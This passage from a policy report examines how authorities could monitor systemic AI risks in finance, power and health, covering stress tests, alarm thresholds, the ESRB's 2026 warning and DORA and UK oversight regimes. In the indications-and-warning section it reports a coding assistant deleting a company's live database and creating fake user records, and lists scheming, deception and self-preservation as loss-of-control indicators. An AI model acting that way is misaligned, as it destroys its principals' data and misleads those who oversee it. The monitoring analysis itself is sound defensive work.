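Authorities have begun to include AI risks in other kinds of tests. Britain's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together financial firms and authorities, has published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI technology, for firms to test themselves against. The Bank of England is adapting its own tests and exercises to include AI-assisted attacks. It is also working with the industry to identify the minimum activities that must continue after a severe disruption, starting with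 payments and the settlement of government bonds. Stress test results will then be easier to judge, because participants will know in advance which failures are unacceptable.

The Bank of England may use its next system-wide exercise to test the effects of turmoil caused by AI, according to unnamed sources in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), but it had not decided. The current exercise, on private markets, already assumes a fall in the value of AI companies, which tests investors' exposure to AI but not what happens when a model stops working.

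In 2024, the US agency CISA ran two discussion exercises on AI security incidents with government agencies and AI companies. The second dealt with an incident in the financial sector. Such exercises test whether people know whom to call and what information they may share, but not whether a bank can process payments without its AI model.

For power grids, the obvious place to test for AI-related failures is GridEx, an exercise on cyber and physical attacks that NERC organises every two years. More than 15,000 people took part in 2023. A future round could combine a sudden drop in electricity demand from data centres, like the one in Virginia in July 2024, with the failure of an AI forecasting tool that several grid operators share.

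### Why stress tests miss failures

Many stress-test scenarios are too mild. In July 2011, the Belgian-French bank Dexia comfortably passed a European stress test, and in October governments had to rescue it. The test had not assumed that any European government would default, although investors already feared it. A test of AI failures would make a similar mistake if it assumed that a supplier recovers within hours or that a rival supplier is always available. Participants have an interest in a mild scenario because they want to pass, so the authority should choose the scenario.

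Testing one sector at a time also hides failures that arise because sectors depend on each other. Suppose that a storm cuts off a region's electricity. The power company can restore it in 20 hours with its repair-planning software, or in 40 hours without it. The software runs in a data centre in the same region, which has enough diesel to run for 12 hours. In its own exercise, the power company assumes that the software works, and reports that it can restore power in 20 hours. The data centre's operator assumes that power returns before the diesel runs out, and reports no interruption.

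In a joint exercise, the software stops after 12 hours, with 60% of the repairs done. The remaining 40% take 16 hours instead of 8, so power returns after 28 hours. Any bank that depends on the data centre loses its service for the last 16 hours. Joint exercises are slow to organise, but an authority can get part of the benefit by asking each company to list the outside services it assumed would keep working and then comparing the lists.

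Exercises also tend to leave out suppliers. Banks can rehearse their response to losing a model, but only its developer knows how quickly it could restore an older version, or which customers would get scarce computing capacity first. In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority said that firms must stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure, as Legal 500 reports. If firms that share a provider run these tests without it, each firm may assume that it will be served first.

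Finally, organisations may not act on what they learn. In 2016, the British government's Exercise Cygnus rehearsed a severe flu pandemic and produced 22 recommendations, of which the government had completed only eight when Covid-19 arrived in 2020. Every weakness found in a test therefore needs a named person responsible for fixing it, a deadline and a second test. In the payment example, the supervisor could give the five firms without a fallback six months to build one, then ask each to run for an hour without its AI filter. Until a firm passes, the supervisor should keep counting it among those that would stop.

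## Deciding when a reading justifies a warning

A monitor may find that half of a country's card payments would stop if one AI model failed. Somebody then has to decide whether that is bad enough to warn people. The usual tool is a threshold, a level at which the monitor raises an alarm. It is set in advance because officials who judge each reading as it arrives can keep finding reasons to wait for the next one.

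### Missed events and false alarms

A threshold can produce missed events, in which a danger sets off no alarm, and false alarms, in which there is no danger. Lowering the threshold reduces missed events but increases false alarms.

False alarms are more common than most people expect. If dangerous conditions hold in 2% of quarters, and an indicator raises an alarm in 80% of dangerous quarters and 10% of safe ones, about 86% of its alarms will be false.

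| In 1,000 quarters | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |

Of 114 alarms, 16 are correct, or about 14%. Safe quarters are so common that false alarms in 10% of them outnumber correct alarms by about six to one.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, acting is worthwhile when

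P(danger | alarm) > C / L

A precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20 is worth taking if the probability exceeds 5%, so the 14% probability after an alarm is enough. A precaution that costs 5 would need 25%. The alarm therefore justifies asking payment firms to prove that their fallbacks work, but not forcing them to replace a supplier. Asking for that proof may also provide better evidence. If a second indicator with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the probability rises to 57%. A second indicator based on the same survey answers as the first would add much less.

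The loss figure should account for how often a shock arrives, because a vulnerability does harm only when one does. If a shock arrives in only one dangerous quarter in four, the precaution prevents an average loss of 5 per dangerous quarter instead of 20. The probability that a quarter is dangerous would then have to exceed 20% to justify the precaution, and this alarm would no longer be enough.

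Nobody knows how often AI creates dangerous conditions, but a supervisor may not need a precise figure to decide whether to act on this alarm. If acting costs 1 and the loss is 20, acting is worthwhile when such conditions hold in more than about 0.7% of quarters. A supervisor who believes the true figure is between 1% and 5% can therefore act without narrowing that range.

The best threshold depends on how much a missed event costs. The table compares three thresholds for one indicator. The last two columns show the total cost of precautions and missed events over 1,000 quarters.

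| Threshold | Dangers caught | Safe quarters with an alarm | Alarms that are right | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 30% | 6% | 333 | 413 |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 14% | 194 | 514 |
| High | 50% | 2% | 34% | 230 | 1,030 |

The middle threshold results in the least total harm when the harm of a miss is set at 20, and the low threshold does when it is set at 100. A monitor should therefore tolerate more false alarms about emergency calls, where a miss does more harm, than about a bank's marketing software.

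### The record for banking crises

Economists have tested thresholds most thoroughly on banking crises. Kaminsky and Reinhart (1999), in *The Twin Crises*, studied 26 banking crises and 76 currency crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. Their "signals approach" takes one indicator at a time, such as share prices or exports, and counts how often it crossed a threshold around the start of a crisis and how often it did so at other times. They judged each indicator by its noise-to-signal ratio:

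noise-to-signal = share of calm periods with an alarm / share of crisis periods with an alarm

A useless indicator has a ratio of 1, and lower is better, but the threshold with the lowest ratio is not always the best choice. In the table above, the ratios are 0.32, 0.13 and 0.04. The lowest belongs to the high threshold, which misses half the dangers and does not give the lowest total cost under either cost assumption. Alessi and Detken (2011) addressed this problem by having the authority state how much weight it gives to each type of error.

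The best-known indicator from later research is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far lending to households and businesses, as a share of the economy, has risen above its long-run trend. Since 2010, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has used it as a guide to how much extra capital banks should build up in a boom. The suggested amount rises steadily from zero at a gap of 2 percentage points to 2.5% of banks' risk-weighted assets at 10 points, so it is 1.25% at 6 points. A small measurement error does less harm when the response grows with the reading than when it depends on a single threshold.

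Even this indicator has serious faults. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) found that American readings often changed greatly once later data came in, because the latest part of a trend is the hardest to estimate. The gap can also stay low for years after a crisis, because the earlier boom has pushed up the trend. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee treated the gap as one piece of evidence, and in 2017 it raised British banks' capital buffer even though the gap was well below zero.

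### Setting thresholds without a history of failures

AI has no comparable set of crises, and even 26 is a small sample. If an indicator caught about 80% of them, its true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 90%. If dangerous conditions hold in 2% of quarters, it would take 325 years to observe 26 dangerous quarters in one country. It would take about 16 years across 20 countries, but only if their failures were independent. A fault at one AI company that stops payments in all 20 countries on the same day counts as a single event.

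The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate than the success rate, because a monitor can count how often an indicator goes off over a few quiet years. Some of those alarms may have correctly identified a vulnerability that no shock exposed. Short outages can partly substitute for major shocks in estimating the success rate. A monitor can record which suppliers its indicator marks as dangerous, then check whether later outages at those suppliers stopped more institutions than outages elsewhere.

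Until there is more evidence, it is better to base thresholds on consequences than on statistics. A grid company can work out that losing more than 1,000 megawatts of demand at once would cause a serious disturbance, even if it has never happened. A payments supervisor can raise an alarm whenever one failure would stop a large share of card payments for longer than the two hours the system can tolerate. People can debate what counts as a large share without a history of disasters to draw on.

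### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies also have to warn about events with few precedents, such as surprise attacks. After the Second World War, American agencies developed a method called indications and warning. Analysts list in advance the steps an enemy would probably take before attacking, called indicators, such as moving troops or building up equipment. An indication is evidence that one of these steps is happening. Enough indications can trigger a response that officials have already planned.

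*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applies the method to AI systems that people can no longer restrain or correct. It uses seven indicators, chosen mainly on the basis of four closed-door discussions with AI companies, researchers and policy experts: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal the system learned wrongly in training, and gradual drift in behaviour. It also proposes a scale of warning levels.

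| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed and corrective measures don't work |

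The scale is hard to apply consistently. In one of the paper's own cases, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database in 2025 and then created more than 4,000 fake user records. As an isolated incident, this belongs at level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link this kind of behaviour to deception, self-preservation and scheming, and the loss of the database was measurable harm. If meeting any one criterion is enough to reach a level, the same case belongs at level 4. They took no position on which level applied when they wrote.

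The most useful part of the method for systemic vulnerabilities is the list of indicators drawn up in advance, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome reading. The method's definitions are harder to apply. The American military defines an indicator by what it reveals about an adversary's intentions or capabilities, but firms that share a supplier have no hostile intentions and are not preparing an attack. Nine of the twelve payment firms in the earlier example could depend on one model for years without any visible change.

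The warning levels transfer worst, because they rise mainly with incidents. The nine firms would stay at level 0 until the model failed, and could all stop that morning. Levels for a systemic vulnerability should rise with exposure instead, as in this invented scale for card payments:

| Level | Reading | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One failure would stop more than a quarter of payments | The head of payments supervision has the firms' fallbacks tested within a month |
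| 2 | The fallbacks fail the test | Each firm's chief executive submits a repair plan within three months |
| 3 | The fallbacks still fail, and attackers are exploiting a flaw in the supplier's software | Each firm's head of operations puts staff on standby the same day |

Level 3 combines the vulnerability with a sign that a shock is more likely. The indications-and-warning method fits best at this level because cyber-attackers have intentions and make preparations.

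### The European warning of June 2026

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) had to decide whether cyber risks from AI justified a warning. On 25 June 2026, it adopted its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026).

Its evidence was mainly about what the models could do. They could find flaws and carry out automated attacks on complex systems, faster and more cheaply than earlier models. Software makers often get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, which works when discoveries are rare but may not when there are many. The ESRB expected malicious actors to obtain comparable models eventually, and attackers to gain more than defenders in the short to medium term. It was concerned about four areas:

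- time, or whether institutions can patch complex systems quickly without breaking them
- the capability of defenders to test their own security with frontier models and to detect and respond to attacks
- concentration, because institutions depend on a few AI providers, which depend in turn on cloud companies and widely used software
- the capability of authorities to keep their stress tests and expectations up to date as models improve.

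The ESRB's warning gives no probability, count of exposed institutions or numerical threshold. That is defensible if the first steps demand little, because more burdensome precautions need stronger evidence. The main step was fairly undemanding. The European Central Bank (ECB) had asked the large banks it supervises to assess the threat and draw up action plans by 31 October. The ESRB also undertook to reassess the situation every quarter, but it didn't state what reading would lead it to withdraw the warning or demand more, so outsiders can't easily judge those reassessments.

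Other authorities were issuing similar warnings. At a meeting on 1 June, members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) noted that rushed patching could add to the problems. On 28 August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reported that Bailey told firms to prepare for several of them being disrupted at once. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, he also stressed the ability to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing installed on them.

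Bailey also asked governments to support the safe release of new models. Many jurisdictions had no protocols for this, according to InfoCom's *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026). The FSB was examining how financial firms could safely use frontier models for cyber defence and how to improve recovery from severe disruptions.

The official assessment became more serious in the autumn. On 26 November, the ESRB's board ranked cyber risk as the greatest systemic threat to the EU's financial system, according to newmoney's *ESRB*. The board noted that faster patching was itself causing frequent interruptions to services. It also wanted the financial sector to prepare in case AI's progress in mathematics weakens current encryption.

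*ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that the ECB's latest review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. Such a widespread finding supports a general warning, but it doesn't help a supervisor choose which bank to visit first. The scores are more useful for that, and would be more useful still if supervisors combined them with each bank's share of critical services.

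Counts of attacks were rising too. The governor of Cyprus's central bank cited about 800 publicly disclosed attacks worldwide in 2025 that were political or targeted critical infrastructure, twice as many as in 2022 (Cyprus Mail, *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns*, 2026). Most of that period came before the models that prompted the ESRB's warning, and better disclosure may explain part of the rise. In December, Clancy's *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (2026) reported calls for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies.

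None of this proves that the warning was right or that it worked. If no systemic attack follows, the warning may have been a false alarm, or the banks may have prevented the attack by acting on it. A better test is whether banks changed their behaviour. The ECB could compare the June and December shares of critical flaws that banks had left unpatched for 30 days, and check how many of the October action plans had led to a completed test. If neither measure shows progress, the warning achieved little, even if it was accurate.

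### The dispute over "wait and see"

In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and other authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It wanted stress tests designed for AI, and it wanted the Treasury, the finance ministry, to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would bring them under direct oversight. The Treasury had had the power to do this for more than a year but had not used it.

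The Bank of England rejected the charge in its 1 April reply. It pointed to its survey of firms, its meetings with practitioners, its 2023 principles on managing models and its analysis of how a fall in AI share prices could hurt the economy. It saw no sign that financial firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that created systemic risk, though it thought the risk could grow quickly. On designation, it said Treasury officials were still gathering evidence.

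The Bank is right that it was not idle, but most of the work it listed was gathering information and talking to firms. It promised to act "when justified" without saying when action would be justified. Its case for patience is reasonable, since rules written too early may suit the wrong technology. It also noted that the industry had welcomed its flexible approach, but that is weak evidence because firms usually prefer fewer new rules.

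Whether waiting is safe depends on how long a response takes compared with how fast the danger grows. If AI use doubles at a steady rate, an authority has to start acting when use reaches

trigger = dangerous level / 2^(response time / doubling time)

Suppose the Bank decided that it would be dangerous for AI agents to initiate 40% of payments without approval, that the share doubles every six months, and that new rules take 18 months. It would have to start writing the rules when the share reaches 5%. If its data were also a year old, it would have to start at a reading of 1.25%, when the problem would still look trivial. These figures are invented, but the Bank could publish its own estimates of the dangerous share, the doubling time and the time needed to make rules. Parliament could then check whether the Bank had a reason to wait.

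### How monitoring fails

Even a well-chosen threshold can stop working once people know about it. In the early 2000s, the English health service expected ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some ambulance services recorded a suspicious number of arrivals just under eight minutes and very few just over, and inspectors found that some had altered the times. Similarly, if a supervisor limits how much a bank may rely on one AI model, the bank could sign a contract with a second supplier and never use its model.

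A supervisor can test for gaming by checking whether readings cluster just below the threshold. If the limit is 25% and 30 banks report between 24% and 25% while only two report between 25% and 26%, some of the figures are probably unreliable, or the banks have adjusted their contracts to the rule. The supervisor should then measure something the banks did not prepare for, such as how many payments the second supplier handled last Tuesday.

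Alarms also fail when people stop responding to them. In 2013, security software at the American retailer Target detected the break-in that led to the theft of about 40 million customers' card details, but staff did not act on the alerts in time. Staff monitoring the indicator in the first example would also be tempted to ignore its alarms, because about six in every seven are false.

A monitor can test how staff respond to alarms by sending an unannounced practice alarm and timing the response. It should also record the decision that followed each real alarm, including a reasoned decision to do nothing. If staff closed the last 30 alarms without asking anyone a question, the next one will probably be useless too. The monitor should then raise the alarm threshold or make the first response easier, for example by having software request the missing information automatically.

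A warning can also be accurate and widely read without specifying who should do what. The ESRB called for a coordinated answer from AI providers, software companies, security firms, volunteer software maintainers, financial institutions and authorities. Any of them could reasonably have expected one of the others to go first. The ECB, by contrast, told particular banks to produce a specific document by a set date.

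Before issuing a warning, the drafter can check that each sentence containing "should" states who has to act, what they have to do and by when, and rewrite any that doesn't. A week after publication, the drafter can phone five of the people responsible and ask what they have done. If they say they are waiting for guidance, the warning has not yet reached anyone who will act on it.

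## Who does the monitoring and what they can compel

A monitor can only act on what it is able to find out, and a warning achieves little if nobody has to respond. Anyone who monitors systemic vulnerabilities from AI needs five things:

- a mandate to look for failures that spread, in every sector they could reach
- access to data, including data that companies would rather keep private
- the technical skill to check what companies report
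- independence from the companies it watches
- somebody who has to act on its findings or explain publicly why not.

No existing body has all five. The bodies with the strongest powers each cover one sector or one type of company. Bodies with a broader scope rely mostly on information that others share voluntarily.

### The candidates

| Body | What it sees | What it can demand | What it misses |
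|---|---|---|---|
| Financial stability bodies | Links between banks, funds and markets | A response to its recommendations | Other sectors |
| Sector regulators | Contracts, incidents and test results of the firms they supervise | Data and repairs from those firms | Many suppliers, and other sectors |
| AI security institutes | What new models can do | Little or nothing, since access is usually by agreement | Who depends on each model |
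| EU AI Office | Developers' documents and safety tests | Documents, access to models, changes to them | Where institutions use the models |
| Cybersecurity agencies | Attacks and software flaws | Varies by country, from nothing to inspections | Model errors that involve no attack or outage |
| AI developers | Customers, requests and outages | Whatever their contracts allow | What customers do with the answers |
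| International bodies | National reports, research and news | Nothing | Most confidential data |
| Universities and civil society | Public models and data | Very little | The systems that firms actually run |

Financial stability bodies have the most suitable mandate because their job is to look for failures that spread. The European Systemic Risk Board, which issued the June 2026 warning, can make recommendations, and the authorities that receive them must follow them or explain why they have not. The Bank of England talks to market participants it does not regulate, which helps it learn about AI use outside the banks. But these bodies are responsible for the financial system, so they are concerned with a hospital mainly as a borrower or customer.

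Sector regulators usually have better data and more direct powers. A bank supervisor can read a bank's contract with its AI supplier and order the bank to repair a fallback that failed. In the EU it can also influence suppliers indirectly, because DORA requires financial firms to include terms on audits, inspections and cooperation with regulators in their contracts, as Mondaq explains. It has less influence over companies outside its sector.

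AI security institutes have technical skill that most regulators lack. The UK institute can measure how well a model attacks a simulated network. But it and its American counterpart test unreleased models by agreement with the developers, who can therefore delay or limit a test. Neither institute has a list of the banks and hospitals that depend on each model. The Bank of England is working with the UK institute on the risks that AI agents pose to finance, combining the Bank's knowledge of financial firms with the institute's knowledge of the models.

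Cybersecurity agencies cover many sectors, but their powers differ. Britain's NCSC advises organisations but cannot order them to install a patch. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services, national authorities can inspect and fine energy companies, hospitals and cloud providers. But these authorities would have no particular reason to notice that several hospitals use a model that misses the same kinds of patients.

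An AI developer knows within minutes that its model has stopped and can see which of its customers are affected. But the developer is not independent, and its information is incomplete. If a bank rents the model through a cloud company, the developer may not know who the customer is. Even with a direct customer, it may be unable to tell whether a request approves a payment or tests a program.

International bodies are best at producing common definitions and methods. The Financial Stability Board's decisions are not binding, and the OECD cannot compel a company to report an incident. The United Nations created an independent scientific panel on AI in 2025, with 40 experts who assess existing research and report every year. The panel can establish what researchers agree on, but annual reports are too slow to warn about a failing supplier.

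Researchers at universities and charities can publish findings that a company or government would rather not hear. They had access to the models they studied, which let them produce most of the evidence that different models make the same mistakes. METR and Redwood Research could study the logs of the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited them. The observatory that Schroeder and colleagues proposed for influence campaigns would also depend on being given access.

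### Critical suppliers under DORA

DORA allows the EU's three financial supervisory authorities to designate a technology company as critical to finance and oversee it directly. *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), from the securities markets authority ESMA, explains how the three authorities chose the first companies. They started with the registers of contracts that financial firms keep, then assessed how important each supplier was to the financial system, which critical functions it supported and how easily firms could replace it. Each company they considered critical could object before the final decision.

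ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies. Besides Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, it includes the data-centre company Equinix, the software company SAP, the telecoms company Orange and the data provider Bloomberg.

No company that mainly develops AI models is on the list. OpenAI and Anthropic were still absent on 2 December 2026, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria, but gave no date. DORA lets a supplier apply for designation without waiting for the authorities to choose it.

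The DORA overseer can already inspect some model developers, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft make AI models as well as selling access to other companies' models. Its inspections can cover any system that contributes to a service for financial firms, so it could ask Google about a Gemini model that a bank rents through Google Cloud. It would have no direct power over OpenAI if the bank rented a model from OpenAI itself.

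Under the law published on EUR-Lex, the overseer can ask a company for contracts, audit reports, incident reports and details of subcontractors. The company may decline a "simple request", but must answer a formal decision. The overseer can also question the company's representatives, examine its records and enter its premises. If the company does not comply after at least 30 days, the overseer must impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

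A company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion has an average daily turnover of €100 million and faces a maximum penalty of €1 million a day. Over six months, this comes to about €180 million, or 0.5% of yearly turnover. A large company might pay that to keep a damaging document private.

The overseer has much less power to make a supplier fix the problems that oversight finds. It can use penalties to enforce requests for information, inspections and reports on the action a supplier has taken, but not to enforce its recommendations. A supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. If the explanation is inadequate, the overseer publishes the supplier's name, unless publication would do disproportionate damage.

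As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend their use of a supplier's service or end the contract. This threat is weakest against the most important suppliers. Authorities designate suppliers partly because firms cannot easily replace them, so an order to stop using one could cause the disruption the authorities want to prevent. The threat would be more credible if every bank had a tested alternative, which is another reason for supervisors to insist on fallback tests.

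The process is also slow for AI. The overseer has three months after an inspection to make recommendations, the supplier has 60 days to answer, and a bank can get up to 60 days' notice of an order. If everyone uses the full time, the order comes about seven months after the inspection, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

The overseer's powers are also weaker outside the EU, where it can inspect premises only if the company consents and the country's authorities do not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported that control over cloud companies could remain limited even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries. The engineers who can change an American company's software may work in Seattle, where the overseer has less power than it does in Dublin or Luxembourg.

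### Britain's critical third parties

Britain's regime covers four companies: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury designated them under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, with effect from 13 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes the designations as the start of a rolling programme.

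A 2023 law created the power to designate, and the regulators' rules took effect in January 2025. In April 2026 Bruce reported for Reuters that Meg Hillier, chair of the Treasury Committee, had complained that the powers were "sitting unused". The July designations only partly met her committee's demand, because they included no company that mainly sells AI models.

The Bank of England said in April that a supplier of AI services could qualify as a critical third party if a failure of those services threatened financial stability. The Treasury decides which suppliers qualify, generally on the recommendation of the Bank, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the FCA, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The drawback of separating this decision from oversight is that regulators who see a dangerous dependence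 have to persuade a ministry that also wants AI companies to invest in the country.

Once the Treasury has designated a company, the three regulators oversee it together and can gather information and make rules for it. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* notes that six fundamental rules apply to every designated company. These rules resemble the broad principles that financial firms already follow. Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026) adds that the companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. The regulators cannot fine a designated company, but they can criticise it publicly. In the extreme case, they can restrict or ban its services to financial firms, though a ban has the same weakness as the EU's suspension order.

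According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the oversight applies only to the systemic services that each company provides to the financial sector. If an outage affects both banks and hospitals, the oversight will therefore produce a detailed account of the effects on banks but not on hospitals.

Neither regime can guarantee that designated companies will stay online. CNA reports that a Google Cloud outage affected several European financial firms for hours in October 2026, and that a Microsoft outage in November lasted 24 hours. Both companies had been on the EU's list for about a year. Nobody knows how often they would have failed without oversight, so the outages don't show that it is useless. The overseers can now demand the companies' internal reports on both outages, which customers are unlikely to see in full.

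### The Commission's powers over AI models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. It can demand documents from a developer and run its own evaluation of a model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require the developer to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with a turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is about €1.1 billion, six times the most it could owe under DORA.

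| | DORA | UK critical third parties | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who comes under it | 19 technology companies | Four cloud and technology companies | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable |
| Who decides | EU financial supervisory authorities | Treasury | The Act's criteria, or the Commission |
| Main purpose | Resilience of services to finance | Resilience of services to finance | Safety of models |
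| Toughest measure | National authorities make firms stop using a service | Ban on services to financial firms | Withdrawal of a model, heavy fines |

The AI Office can make a developer change a model, which a bank supervisor cannot. But the Office has no register of the institutions that rely on the model. If it ordered a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, it might cause the kind of payment failure that a stress test should examine. Before ordering a withdrawal, it should ask financial, energy and health authorities which critical functions would stop and how long their operators would need to switch to an alternative.

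The Act does measure dependence on a model, by counting its business users. The Commission can consider this number when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The count does not distinguish power companies from other businesses. Hacker and colleagues object that even these wider criteria remain tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

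Independent experts can also trigger an investigation. The Act provides for a scientific panel that can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a risk at EU level. This is a kind of early-warning system, but the panel's job is to monitor models. An alert about an old model that works as intended would be unusual, even if half of a country's payments depended on it.

### The American position

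The United States has no federal law that designates AI companies as critical suppliers across sectors. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets banking regulators examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks, without drawing up a public list of suppliers. Other sectors have their own authorities, such as FERC for the grid, but none is responsible for combining information across sectors.

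On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and courts cannot enforce it. An auditor might find useful information, but a monitor would need the company's permission to see it. An audit of a developer's controls also does not have to list the hospitals that depend on its models.

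State laws in California and New York require frontier developers to report certain serious incidents. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has broader authority under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order companies to report on their business, even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their partnerships and investments. It could probably also require developers to report how many banks, utilities and hospitals they each serve.

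### The gap between sectors

Suppose one AI company's model supports services in three sectors, and each sector's monitor raises an alarm when a single failure would stop more than 25% of critical services.

| Monitor | How the supplier appears in its records | Critical services that would stop | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervisor | The AI company's Irish subsidiary | 18% of card payments | No |
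| Health authority | A vendor of patient records | 20% of hospital alert systems | No |
| Grid regulator | A reseller of forecasting software | 15% of demand forecasts | No |

No monitor raises an alarm, although all three services would fail on the same day. The failures could also make each other worse. A hospital that loses its alerts might call in extra nurses, who could have trouble getting to work if petrol stations cannot take cards. Combining the records would not be enough to reveal the danger, because the AI company's own name appears in only one of them. The monitors would first have to trace each product to its model and each subsidiary to its parent. Oracle is an existing example on a small scale, since the EU designated its Dutch subsidiary and Britain designated its British one.

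The law encourages cooperation within finance much more than between sectors. *Chapter VII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's reproduction of part of DORA, shows that financial authorities and the overseer must promptly exchange relevant information about critical suppliers. DORA also provides for joint exercises across banking, insurance and securities markets. But a financial authority can choose whether to consult the authorities that supervise a supplier under NIS2 before it orders banks to stop using that supplier. The FCA reports a memorandum on sharing information about critical suppliers, which should help regulators who oversee the same cloud companies under similar financial rules but does not provide information to health regulators.

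EU countries keep lists of the essential services covered by NIS2, including hospitals and energy companies. The lists don't show which AI models each institution uses, but they could serve as a common index for a map of those dependencies.

### A central early-warning body

A single body could collect warning signs from every sector. Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed a version of this in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). Each week, the federal government would bring together technical leaders from frontier AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign and open-weight models. They would write a classified assessment of the most dangerous plausible explanation, the evidence for and against it, and the steps that would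 reduce the risk.

The assessment would go to one senior White House official with the authority to order tests, start an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly argues that this would require no new agency or law. Her model is CISA's Joint Cyber Defence Collaborative, where rival companies shared sensitive information about attacks, imperfectly but with practical results.

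The best part of the plan is that it makes one official responsible, because most monitoring proposals only produce a report. The weekly schedule also makes it harder to leave a worrying signal until the next annual survey. But the council would mostly see what AI companies and intelligence agencies see. It might learn quickly that agents had escaped from a test, yet not know that nine of twelve payment firms depend on the same model. It would need banks, utilities and hospitals, or their regulators, to supply information about such dependence.

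A permanent body with legal powers to collect such data from every sector would fill the gap, but it would be harder to set up. It would need new laws in many countries, staff who understand both power stations and language models, and cooperation from regulators who may resent it. Britain took about three years from passing its law to designating four companies in one sector. If an AI body took as long, most institutions would already have replaced the models it studied first.

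### A network of sector monitors

A cheaper option is to leave data collection with the sector authorities, which could each send the others a short table every quarter. The table would list the parent company of each AI supplier, the models it provides, the critical functions that depend on them and the share of those functions that lack a tested fallback. In the example above, the three authorities would discover the common supplier when they compared their tables.

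The Financial Stability Board encourages authorities within a country to share more data, partly to cover a wider range of firms. Britain has a forum where the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom, the competition authority and the data protection regulator cooperate on digital matters, and the Bank of England works with it. A network meant to find the supplier in the example would also need to include health and energy regulators. In the EU, NIS2 allows authorities to jointly assess risks in critical technology supply chains, and they could choose to assess AI models.

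A network can be ready in months because it uses powers that regulators already have. But nobody in it is responsible for the combined risk across sectors. The bank supervisor could point out that only 18% of payments were at risk and leave the problem to the others. The authorities should therefore agree in advance who will question a shared supplier, for example the one whose sector would be harmed first, and give that authority 30 days to report back. A network would also learn little about organisations that no authority regularly surveys, such as local newspapers or small water companies.

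### Reports from developers

Governments could instead require AI developers to report how much each sector uses their models. Reports from a handful of developers could cover more institutions than thousands of questionnaires, and would also include customers that don't know which model their software contains.

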